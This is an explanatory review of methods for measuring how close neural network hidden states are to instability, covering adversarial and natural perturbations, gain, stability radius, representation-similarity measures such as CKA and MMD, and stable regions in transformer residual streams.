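# Measuring How Close Hidden Representations in Neural Networks Are to Instability

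## Hidden states, perturbations and the meanings of instability

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, into an output through many intermediate lists of numbers. A small change to the input also changes these lists. Sometimes the change dies out before it reaches the output, and sometimes it grows until the network gives a different answer. Since 2013, machine learning researchers have tried to measure how close a network is to such a change in its answer on a given input, at first to understand attacks on image classifiers and more recently to find out when a language model's answer is fragile. They group these measurements under "robustness" or "stability", and use "instability" for several different quantities that can give conflicting results for the same input.

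### From input to answer

A network does its work in layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. The next layer then does the same to the result. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, writes the step as

$$z_{l+1} = \sigma(W_l z_l + b_l),$$

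where $z_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$: the vector the network holds at that depth while it processes one particular input.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a vector for each one, called the token embedding. These vectors then pass through a series of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Each of these computes a vector and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream therefore equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. For a transformer, "hidden state" will mean the residual stream at one layer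 and one token position. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream. If an edit to the text shifts the stream at layer 10, and the later layers add the same vectors as they would have without the edit, the same shift appears in the final layer's output. Later layers can amplify or cancel the shift only by adding different vectors.

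At the end, the model has to turn the final hidden state $h$ into a choice of next token. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, set out the standard recipe. Every token $i$ in the vocabulary has its own output vector $w_i$, and its score, or logit, is the dot product $z_i = w_i \cdot h$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$o_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

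(Real models also rescale the state just before this step. Take $h$ to be the state after rescaling.)

For example, suppose a toy model has two possible answers, A and B, and its final hidden state is (2, 1). The answer vector for A is (1, 0) and the one for B is (0, 1). The logits are therefore 2 and 1, and softmax gives A a probability of 73%. The margin, which is the leading answer's score minus its closest rival's, is 1.

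Papers define the margin slightly differently. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, subtract log-probabilities instead of logits. This gives the same number for single-token answers, because log-softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit. They measure the margin from the model's chosen answer, so it is never negative. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, measure it from the correct answer, so it is negative when the model is wrong.

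### Random, natural and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a copy that people can't distinguish from the original.

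Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and one of their experiments shows why such inputs need a separate name from noisy ones. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then searched for the smallest change to each test image that would make the network misread it. The changes averaged about 0.06 per pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The error rate reached 100% because they kept searching until each image failed. Random noise of the same size raised the error rate only from 2% to 2.2%.

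The size of a perturbation tells us very little about its effect unless we also know how its direction was chosen. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why with simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of typical size $m$. An attacker changes every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then raises the sum, for a total of $\epsilon m n$. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel. With 10,000 inputs and weights of equal size, the attacker moves the sum by $10{,}000\,\epsilon m$, while random noise typically moves it by about $100\,\epsilon m$.

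*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the square-root relationship for linear classifiers. A linear classifier with $d$ inputs tolerates random noise roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the worst-case perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers and adds an intermediate case, semi-random noise, in which an attacker searches for the worst direction within a randomly drawn subspace. Testing a network with random noise alone is therefore likely to make it look much safer than it is.

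Natural perturbations are input changes that arise in ordinary use, such as typos, stray spaces, a reworded question or a photograph taken at a slight angle. They aren't chosen to do harm, but they aren't random directions either. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied text edits of this kind to six multiple-choice benchmarks, using only kinds of edit that don't change the correct answer. It tested two leading models of 2025 and smaller open ones. The most damaging word-level edit, such as a typo or an extra space, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was run with minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.4% for Claude and 5.7% for GPT-5.

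Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because tokens are discrete. An attacker has to swap whole tokens, so a "small" perturbation means few swaps. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a method that picks positions at random, uses the gradient at each token's embedding to shortlist the 50 replacements that look most harmful, tries them all and keeps the worst. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions. The guided swaps damaged the output more in all six models they tested, so the direction of a perturbation matters for text as well. To make a truly small change, researchers have to perturb the embeddings or a later hidden state, which are continuous.

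The categories overlap. Wani and colleagues, who study models that answer questions about images, count among their natural perturbations a text overlay such as "Answer is X". They chose X so that it was never the model's own answer, and they describe the overlay as a form of prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into a model's input, so it is hard to see why it counts as natural.

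### High gain

Szegedy and colleagues described instability in mathematical terms as a small change at the input that becomes a large change in the last layer. The displacement is the distance between a hidden state with the perturbation and the same state without it. The gain is the displacement at a later point divided by the size of the change at an earlier point. A gain above 1 means the change has grown.

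Kent measured how small perturbations grow in ResNet18, an image network with 18 layers. The perturbations had size 0.0001, and a search chose them to try to move the output as far as possible. The difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs grew about 747-fold by the output, or 44% per layer if spread evenly. That is a root-mean-square change of only about 0.07 per class score, which is too small to change the predicted class when its score leads by a wide margin.

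Two mathematical objects describe gain in general. Write $f$ for the part of the network that turns an earlier vector $x$ into a later one. The Jacobian is the table of all its partial derivatives,

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j},$$

so each entry says how fast output number $i$ changes when input number $j$ changes a tiny bit. Multiplying the Jacobian by a tiny change to $x$ gives, very nearly, the resulting change in $f(x)$. It describes one state only, and has to be computed afresh for the next.

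The Lipschitz constant is the largest gain that $f$ can produce between any two inputs at all. In the notation of the survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, it is

$$\mathrm{Lip}[f] = \sup_{u \neq v} \frac{\|f(u) - f(v)\|}{\|u - v\|},$$

where "sup" means, in effect, the maximum. If $u$ and $v$ may be anything, the constant is global; if they have to stay within some neighbourhood, it is local. Getting a useful value for a large network is a hard problem in itself. A gain that somebody has measured from one pair of runs can't exceed the Lipschitz constant, but it may lie far below it, and Hu and colleagues are explicit that their own gain figures are neither Lipschitz constants nor guarantees.

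### A small stability radius

The stability radius is the size of the smallest change to the hidden state that flips the answer (or, in some definitions, alters the output probabilities by a stated amount). It is needed to locate where the answer changes, because high gain does not indicate this.

The toy model's radius can be worked out by hand. A and B tie wherever the two coordinates of the hidden state are equal. The nearest such point to (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that, for linear scores in general, this distance equals the difference between the two scores divided by the distance between the two answer vectors. Here that is 1 divided by the length of (1, −1), which is √2, so the result is again about 0.71.

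Now suppose a change of size 0.1 happens somewhere earlier in the network.

- With a gain of 5, it displaces the final state by 0.5. That is less than 0.71, so the answer stays A whichever way the displacement points.
- With a gain of 10, the displacement is 1.0, and the answer can flip. If it points straight at the boundary, the state lands at about (1.29, 1.71) and B wins.

Even with a gain of 10, the displacement crosses the boundary only if it points within 45 degrees of the shortest route there, which covers a quarter of all directions in the plane. A displacement along (1, 1) raises both logits equally and leaves the margin at 1. One pointing directly away from the boundary increases A's margin to 2.41.

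Gain alone doesn't determine whether an early change flips the answer, because final states can have very different radii even with the same answer vectors. A final state of (20, 1) is about 13.4 from the boundary, so an early change of 0.1 with a gain of 10 can't flip the answer. A final state of (2, 1.9) is only 0.07 from the boundary, so a gain of 0.8 is enough to flip it, even though the change shrinks from 0.1 to 0.08. Hu and colleagues make the same point about real language models, where a change that shrinks through the layers is not necessarily safe and a harmless rewording of a question may well have a gain above 1.

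### Closeness to the edge of a stable region

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found signs that the early hidden states of trained transformers fall into regions where the output hardly changes, with sharp changes at the borders. Instability can therefore also mean that a state lies near one of these borders.

The toy model has no flat regions because its logits change at a constant rate everywhere. Flat regions in the logits require nonlinear layers between the hidden state and the output. In a second toy model, the remaining layers turn a single number $x$ into a margin for A over B of tanh(50$x$). This is an S-shaped curve, close to −1 on the left and +1 on the right, with a steep climb around zero. At $x$ = 0.1 the slope is about 0.009, so any tiny change shrinks more than a hundredfold and the state looks very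 stable if judged by its gain. But a step of 0.1 to the left reaches the tie, and a slightly longer one changes the answer to B. Extending the slope at $x$ = 0.1 as a straight line would put the tie about 110 units away.

In that case the answer flips at the edge of the region, but a region's edge and a flip don't have to coincide. A sharp border might separate a region where A has a probability of 99% from one where it has 60%, so A is the answer on both sides. And the state (2, 1) in the first toy model is fairly close to a flip, even though that model's space has no sharp borders.

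### What accuracy and confidence can hide

Accuracy measures whether the answers were right on the inputs tested. Confidence, the softmax probability of the leading answer, is an unreliable guide to what would happen nearby because it depends on the scale of the logits. In the first toy model, multiplying both answer vectors by 10 raises the logits to 20 and 10 and the probability of A from 73% to 99.995%, but the boundary doesn't move and the state is still 0.71 away from it. Liu and colleagues make this case for looking at the hidden state directly. Confident mistakes are also easy to produce in practice. One of the digit-reading networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked got 89.4% of the adversarial examples wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

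Hidden states can also move a long way without changing the answer. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the model that Wani and colleagues report on most fully, text overlays changed about 19% of answers, yet the average displacement was 78% of the typical distance between unrelated images. Some of that movement may reflect different wording, since the states were averaged over freely generated answers. But the overlays also moved states recorded before the model had generated anything. With an open-ended question, the average cosine similarity to the original state, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, fell to 0.87, compared with 0.99 when the picture was only shifted. Whether such movement predicts a wrong answer is a separate question, and the obvious baseline for an internal measure is the margin, which takes almost no extra computation for anyone with access to the logits.

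## Measuring how far a perturbation moves hidden states

Measuring displacement takes two runs of the same network with the same weights. One run processes the clean input and the other the perturbed input, and the researcher saves the hidden states from both. Subtracting one state from the other at layer $l$ gives a vector, and the displacement is its length:

$$d_l = \|\tilde h_l - h_l\|,$$

where $h_l$ is the clean state and $\tilde h_l$ the perturbed one. The researcher usually divides this by some measure of scale, repeats the procedure for many perturbations and inputs, and averages.

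In text, an edit can change the number of tokens. If a typo turns one token into three, every later word shifts by two positions, and subtracting the states at position 50 compares two different words. To measure the state at a mistyped word, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, used only typos that kept the token count the same. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, split the same text into tokens in unusual ways, such as "probable" into "prob" and "able", so they had to compare the states at the last token of each prompt, whatever its position.

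The result also depends on whether we average the displacement vectors or their lengths. If one perturbation moves a state by (3, 0) and another moves it by (−3, 0), the average length is 3, but the average vector is zero. Jain and colleagues averaged the vectors first and reported the variance around that average separately, which distinguishes a shift that all the perturbations share from scatter in different directions.

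### What to divide by

Take a clean state of (3, 4), which has length 5. Doubling it gives (6, 8), a displacement of 5. Rotating it by 60 degrees without changing its length also moves it by exactly 5. The relative displacement,

$$\frac{\|\tilde h_l - h_l\|}{\|h_l\|},$$

is 1 in both cases. The cosine distance,

$$1 - \frac{\tilde h_l \cdot h_l}{\|\tilde h_l\|\,\|h_l\|},$$

is 0 for the doubled state and 0.5 for the rotated one.

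Relative displacement corrects for the general growth of the residual stream, which can be large. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) replaced the last token's state at layer 26 of Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, with a random vector. The raw displacement grew nearly fourfold, from 121.8 at that layer to 466.7 at layer 35. Almost all of this increase came from growth in the stream itself, since the clean state's length rose from 86.2 to 309.2 over the same layers. The relative displacement only went from 1.41 to 1.51.

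Cosine distance ignores length. This matters little for ordinary typos, which David and colleagues found hardly change a state's length, but it can hide other changes. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes of direction with changes of length, both of size 5 at layer 8. By the final layer, the displacement was 123.8 for the changes of direction and 38.9 for the changes of length. Cosine distance would have been zero for the changes of length when they were first applied. Most of the relative gap between the two displacements developed while the intervention was still running, from layer 8 to layer 15. After that, they grew by similar factors, 3.4 and 3.1.

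The gain between layers $k$ and $l$ is $d_l / d_k$. Dividing by $d_k$ corrects for the size of the initial change, so experiments with different amounts of noise can be compared, but it doesn't correct for the growth of the stream. In the Qwen experiment, the gain was 3.8 and the clean state grew 3.6-fold, so the perturbation grew by 7% relative to the clean state.

A further problem is that hidden states often have a large component in common. Consider two clean states, (100, 0) and (100, 2). A displacement of 1 is only 1% of either state's length, but it is half the distance between them. David and colleagues found a shared component of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, where the last-token states of different prompts were only 34.6 degrees apart on average at layer 31. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne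 (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore divide by the median distance between clean states:

$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\tilde h_i - h_i\|}{\operatorname{median}_{i,j}\|h_i - h_j\|},$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the inputs. This cancels both the shared component and the overall scale of the network's states, which makes it the most useful of these quantities for comparing networks. Its value depends on the choice of clean inputs, though. Prompts that are all about one topic probably have states closer together than a varied set, and the same displacement will then look larger.

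### Comparing whole sets of states

Hidden states can have the same mean displacement whether they all move in one direction or scatter, and whether they land among the states of other ordinary inputs or somewhere no clean input reaches. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the whole set of clean states with the whole set of perturbed ones.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) describe in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, is a general way to compare two samples. It is the difference between the samples' averages of a smooth function, chosen from a large class to make that difference as large as possible. A similarity function makes it possible to compute the MMD without searching that class. Ismalej and colleagues use $k(u,v) = \exp(-\gamma\|u-v\|^2)$, which is 1 for identical states and near 0 for distant ones, and set $\gamma$ from the median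 distance between states. The squared MMD is then the average similarity among clean states, plus the average among perturbed states, minus twice the average between the two groups.

MMD is large when the perturbed states as a group occupy a different region from the clean ones. It does not depend on which state came from which input. If a perturbation swapped each "cat" state with a "dog" state, the displacements would be large but the MMD would be zero.

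Ismalej and colleagues test whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the labels "clean" and "perturbed" 1,000 times and counting how often the shuffled MMD is at least as large. This test is weak when both groups come from the same inputs. Each perturbed state starts out close to its clean partner, so the two groups resemble each other more than random halves of the pool do, and a small shift that affects every state can go undetected. Swapping labels only within each pair would avoid this problem.

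Neighbour recovery does use the pairing between clean and perturbed states. For each perturbed state, Ismalej and colleagues find the 10 nearest clean states and check whether its own clean version is among them. The recovery rate is the fraction of inputs that pass this check, so it depends on how large the displacements are relative to the local spacing of the states. If clean states lie 1 apart along a line, a displacement of 0.4 along it leaves each perturbed state closest to its own clean version, but if they lie 0.01 apart, the same displacement leaves dozens of other clean states closer.

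Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare neural networks. Put the clean states in a matrix $X$ with one row per input, put the perturbed states in $Y$ in the same order, and subtract the mean from every column. The usual, linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

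where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As Kornblith and colleagues show, this amounts to making a table of dot products between every pair of inputs, once for the clean states and once for the perturbed ones, and measuring how well the two tables match. The result is 1 if the inputs have the same pattern of similarities in both.

CKA stays at 1 when a perturbation adds the same vector to every state, however large the vector is, because subtracting the column means removes it. CKA falls if the states instead move the same distance in different directions, because this changes their positions relative to one another.

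Rotating all the states together, or multiplying them all by the same number, also leaves CKA unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because two separately trained networks can represent the same information along different axes. The property is a drawback for measuring instability in one network because the later layers have fixed weights, so rotating every state could change every answer while CKA stayed at 1.

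CKA has other weaknesses. It is close to 1 even for unrelated random states if there are many more dimensions than inputs, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so both tables of dot products look alike. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias. A few extreme states can also lower CKA. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), moving 2% of the points far enough brought both CKA and a measure based on shared neighbours close to zero. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari (2023) reports ways to change a model's CKA value without much change in what the model does.

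Neighbour overlap is the share of nearest neighbours that two sets of states have in common. It depends only on the order of the distances between states, while CKA also depends on how large those distances are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two sets with all their distances in the same order can pass a test based on neighbours and fail one based on CKA.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a set of states really varies, which can be far smaller than the number of coordinates. Chan and colleagues estimate it from each state's two nearest neighbours. If these are at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$, the estimate for $N$ states is

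$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln(r_2^i / r_1^i)}.$$

In higher dimensions, there is more room just beyond the first neighbour, so the second tends to be only slightly further away. An average log-ratio of 0.5 indicates two dimensions, and 0.1 indicates ten. If the clean states lie on a flat sheet, moving each by the same distance within the sheet leaves the dimension at two. Moving them off the sheet in random directions raises the estimate, even when the mean displacement is the same.

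### Kent's susceptibility ratio

Kent's work on image classifiers is an early attempt to summarise this kind of growth in one number per network. The idea comes from chaos theory, which studies systems where small differences in the starting point grow until the outcomes are unrelated. If the difference grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$ over time $t$, the rate $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value means that differences grow.

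Kent illustrates this with a rule that doubles a number and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.37 and 0.38, five steps lead to 0.84 and 0.16. On a circle where 1 meets 0, these are 0.32 apart, so the initial gap of 0.01 has doubled five times and $\lambda$ is ln 2, or 0.693.

In a neural network, Kent treats depth as time. With $L$ layers, the susceptibility ratio for an input $x$ and an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is

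$$\psi = e^{\lambda L} = \frac{|f(x+\delta) - f(x)|}{|\delta|},$$

where $f$ is the whole network. This is the gain from input to output. Kent's search for each perturbation took five gradient steps and reset the perturbation to a fixed size after each one. The networks were trained to recognise 101 kinds of food, and Kent used only photographs that all of them classified correctly.

The growth of about 747-fold through ResNet18 corresponds to $\lambda$ = 0.368 per layer. Kent then took the geometric mean of the growth ratio over many images and perturbation sizes for five ResNets. The means were 781 for ResNet18, 791 for ResNet34, 854 for ResNet50, 893 for ResNet101 and 847 for ResNet152.

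These values depend on an unusual definition of distance. Kent divides the sum of squared differences by the number of coordinates before taking the square root, which gives the typical change per coordinate. Because an image has far more coordinates than the 101 output scores, this definition gives a larger gain than ordinary Euclidean distance does. For the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a gain of 747 by Kent's definition would be about 19 in Euclidean distance. His ratios are useful for comparing his networks with each other, but they can't be compared directly with gains that other papers calculate from Euclidean distance.

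ResNets have connections that carry each state forward and add to it, much like the residual stream. Kent also built plain convolutional networks without these connections and varied their depth. The ratios for networks with 32 channels were as follows.

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random inputs | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 15 | 109 | 96 |
| Trained, with food photographs | 579 | 1,470 | 2,144 | 2,361 | 3,163 | 2,046 |

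The untrained networks show the steep growth the analogy predicts, at least up to 32 layers. In the trained networks, the ratio starts high and then levels off, which Kent describes as closer to logarithmic than exponential growth.

The ResNets fit an exponential law even less well. If ResNet18's rate of 0.368 per layer applied to ResNet152, the ratio would be around 10²⁴, but Kent measured 847. One reason is that differences can't grow forever in a bounded space. In the doubling example, one more step would take the gap from 0.32 to 0.64, but points on that circle are at most 0.5 apart, so the actual gap is 0.36. Normalisation steps in the networks also rescale the states and undo some of the growth.

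Another reason is that successive layers amplify changes in different directions. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) estimated the most that each layer, and the whole stack of layers, could amplify a tiny change in two small language models. In the six-layer model at the end of training, the product of the individual layers' gains was over a hundred million, but the estimated gain for the whole stack was roughly a thousand. Each layer came to amplify more during training, but the directions that consecutive layers amplify became less aligned, so the total gain changed much less.

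The rate also varies between inputs and between parts of a network. Storm, Linander and Bec (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, point out that the average exponent can be zero while some inputs have large positive exponents. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a version of the exponent to language models and reports that earlier layers damp small changes and deeper layers amplify them, though its illustration uses a single short sentence.

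Kent found that networks with higher ratios had lower accuracy after an attack. Among the plain networks, the correlation was −0.911 for perturbations of size 0.01. Among the ResNets, whose ratios are all similar, the relationship was weak. The strong correlation is less informative than its size suggests, because both quantities come from attacks that push the output as far as possible. It also compares whole networks, so it is not evidence that the ratio can identify the fragile inputs within one network.

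Kent proposed a way to combine the ratio with the margin for a single input. Suppose the first two of a network's five class scores are 2.1 and 0.6. The nearest tie is where both equal 1.35, about 0.47 away by Kent's definition of distance. If the network's ratio is 25, the input would have to change by about 0.47/25, or 0.019, to reach the tie. Kent warns that this substantially overestimates the distance guaranteed to be safe, because the ratio is an average and some perturbations have a higher gain.

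### Six kinds of damaged text

Chan and colleagues applied several of these measures to language models. They damaged 300 passages from Wikipedia articles in six ways and ran them through four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models. They measured two effects on the output. Output divergence is the number of single edits needed to turn one generated text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Negative log-likelihood is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that actually come next. For the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%, the worst type of damage differed between the two measures.

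| Change to the text | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Random characters changed the generated text most, while random tokens harmed prediction most. In the hidden states, CKA was lowest for random characters and typos and stayed fairly high for shuffling. Random characters and typos lowered the intrinsic dimension in early layers, whereas random tokens raised it the most. No single measure would have shown this pattern, which is the paper's main finding.

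Some of the differences come from the method. A rate of 30% means 30% of characters for the first two kinds of damage and 30% of tokens or words for most of the others. Changing 30% of characters at random damages about five in six five-letter words, so the rows don't represent equal amounts of damage. The method can also explain the low CKA values for characters and typos, because these edits change the number of tokens, and Chan and colleagues cut all the texts to 128 tokens without realigning the words. They acknowledge that the CKA values for four of the six kinds mix real movement with this mismatch. Only random tokens and shuffling keep the token count fixed, and shuffling still changes which tokens are in which positions.

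The profiles only partly carried over to other models. After adjusting for each family's performance on clean text, random tokens at the 30% rate raised the negative log-likelihood by 0.86 less in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, while shuffling raised it by 0.30 more. Random tokens changed the intrinsic dimension more in GPT-2, even though they affected prediction less. These mixed results make it hard to call either family more robust.

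Chan and colleagues also studied the 144 attention heads, the separate units within attention layers, of the smallest GPT-2. They used activation patching, restoring one head's clean output in the damaged run and measuring how much of the lost performance returned. More performance returned for heads whose weights tend to promote the token they attend to. The rank correlation was 0.76 for random tokens and 0.64 for shuffling, and it fell to 0.73 and 0.51 after controlling for the head's layer and weight size. Because this is only a correlation across heads, something other than copying may explain it.

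In GPT-2, the guided token swaps described earlier lowered CKA more and raised the intrinsic dimension more than random tokens in the same positions did, so here the internal measures did agree with the damage to the output.

### Noise size, direction, layer and position

Kent found that the susceptibility ratio was fairly stable when the perturbation size varied by a factor of 1,000. In other cases, the result can depend strongly on step size. In the earlier toy model with a margin of tanh(50$x$), a tiny step from $x$ = 0.1 has a gain of about 0.009, while a step of 0.2 to the left changes the margin from nearly 1 to nearly −1, a gain of 10. If the steps are very small, rounding error can also be larger than the effect.

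The direction of the perturbation matters too, because random noise mostly misses the directions in which a network is most sensitive. If a paper reports "the gain" without stating how the direction was chosen, that gain could be a typical value or close to the worst case.

The choice of layer can change the conclusion. Jain and colleagues tracked last-token displacement in OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, through its training. The average displacement shrank at the other layers they examined but grew at layer 32, for both unusual token splits and typos. Layer 32 differs from layer 31 only by a final normalisation step, which divides the state by its typical coordinate size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Whether training appears to make the model steadier therefore depends on whether the state is recorded just before or just after this step.

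Token position has a similarly large effect. In the three models that David and colleagues tested, a typo rotated the state at the mistyped token by between 43 and 56 degrees on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about 10 tokens. A typo ten tokens before the end of the prompt rotated the last state by 4.7 degrees, while replacing the final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees. Last-token displacement therefore depends heavily on where the edit falls, so prompt length is a confound when edits are made at random positions.

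Averaging over all tokens reduces the dependence on position but dilutes local effects. If one token in a hundred moves by 50 and the rest by 1, the average is about 1.5. Averaging the states before subtracting them can shrink the result further, because movements in opposite directions cancel. The last token's final state is the natural choice for predicting the next token, since the logits depend on it alone. But later tokens can also attend to earlier positions, so a small displacement at the last token doesn't rule out a larger effect further into the model's answer.

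## Perturbing hidden states directly and mapping stable regions

A change to the input can only move a hidden state to places that some input reaches, and in text the smallest edit is a whole token. Researchers get around both limits by changing the hidden state itself. They run the network up to some layer, replace the state $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is a vector of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the size of the step, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The drawback is that $h'$ may be a state no input would ever produce, so the response to it may not reflect how the network behaves in use.

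The researcher then measures the displacement at a late layer, or compares the two output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If token $i$ has probability $P_i$ in the clean run and $Q_i$ in the perturbed run, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

which is 0 when the distributions are identical. In the first toy model, moving the final state from (2, 1) to the tie at (1.5, 1.5) lowers A's probability from 73% to 50%, a KL divergence of 0.11. The size of the divergence doesn't show whether the answer flips. It is 0.46 in the earlier case where A falls from 99% to 60% and still wins, but only 0.0008 if A falls from 51% to 49% and loses.

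Adding a vector usually changes the length of the state as well as its direction. Many experiments therefore rotate the state instead:

$$h' = h\cos\theta + \|h\|\,u\sin\theta,$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to $h$. The angle $\theta$ then gives the size of the perturbation.

### Random, real and learned directions

The simplest option is to perturb the hidden state in a uniformly random direction. But real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so researchers often draw random states with the same mean and covariance as real ones and step towards those. Another option is to step towards the hidden state that the network produces for an unrelated input.

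The third choice is a learned feature direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many vectors. Many of the dictionary vectors correspond to recognisable concepts, and researchers use them as candidates for the "features" that the model computes with.

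### Plateaus in GPT-2

Interest in stable regions grew out of superposition, the theory that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Each active feature then adds a little noise to the others. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reasoned that such a network needs some form of error correction to stop this noise from building up. They therefore predicted that small perturbations of a real state would have little effect on the output, and that a perturbation along a feature direction would start to affect the output at a smaller size than one in a random direction.

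A random step changes any given feature much less than a step of the same length along that feature. Hidden states in the smallest GPT-2 have 768 numbers, and a random direction in that space typically overlaps with a given feature direction by 1/√768, or about 0.036. A random step of length 50 therefore changes the feature by about 1.8, while a step of that length along the feature changes it by 50. If the later layers suppress any change smaller than 5, most of the random step disappears.

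Heimersheim and Mendel tested this by rotating the last token's state after the first block. Around real states, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random states with a realistic mean and covariance, the divergence rose immediately. They called the flat area around a real state an activation plateau. Heimersheim warned that the result could be trivial, showing only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on states it never normally produces.

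The second prediction also seemed to hold, because steps towards other real states left the plateau sooner than steps towards random ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured this difference over 1,000 perturbations of each kind. The final layer's displacement rose most steeply at an average step length of 20.6 towards real states and 26.2 towards random ones.

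They also built artificial states out of SAE features. The plateaus around these states were weaker than those around real states, even when they matched how often the features normally occur and the angles between them. Matching these two properties is therefore not enough to reproduce a full plateau, at least with the features this SAE found.

### Sharp changes between two prompts

Janiak and colleagues looked at what lies between two real states. They took the last token's states $A$ and $B$ from two prompts, after the first layer, and fed 50 evenly spaced points on the line between them into the rest of the network. If $F$ is the function that turns the patched state into the final hidden state, they measured

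$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|$$

and divided it by $d(1)$, so that every curve ends at 1. A network that responds at a constant rate gives a straight line with a slope of 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, one pair of prompts began with "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" or "in". The curve stayed nearly flat, jumped, and became nearly flat again. For a pair that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the first two states were in different stable regions and the second two probably shared one. The evidence for the shared region is indirect because dividing by $d(1)$ removes the size of the change, so a straight line means the output changed steadily but not necessarily by a small amount.

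They then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts through models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The jump sharpened during training and was sharper in larger models. In OLMo, the sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. A steeper median curve could mean that more pairs have a border between them, or that existing borders are sharper. Two-dimensional maps of OLMo-7B suggest both happen. Before training, the maps show a smooth blend between the outputs of three real states. Later they show distinct areas with increasingly sharp borders, and in some maps an area seems to split in two.

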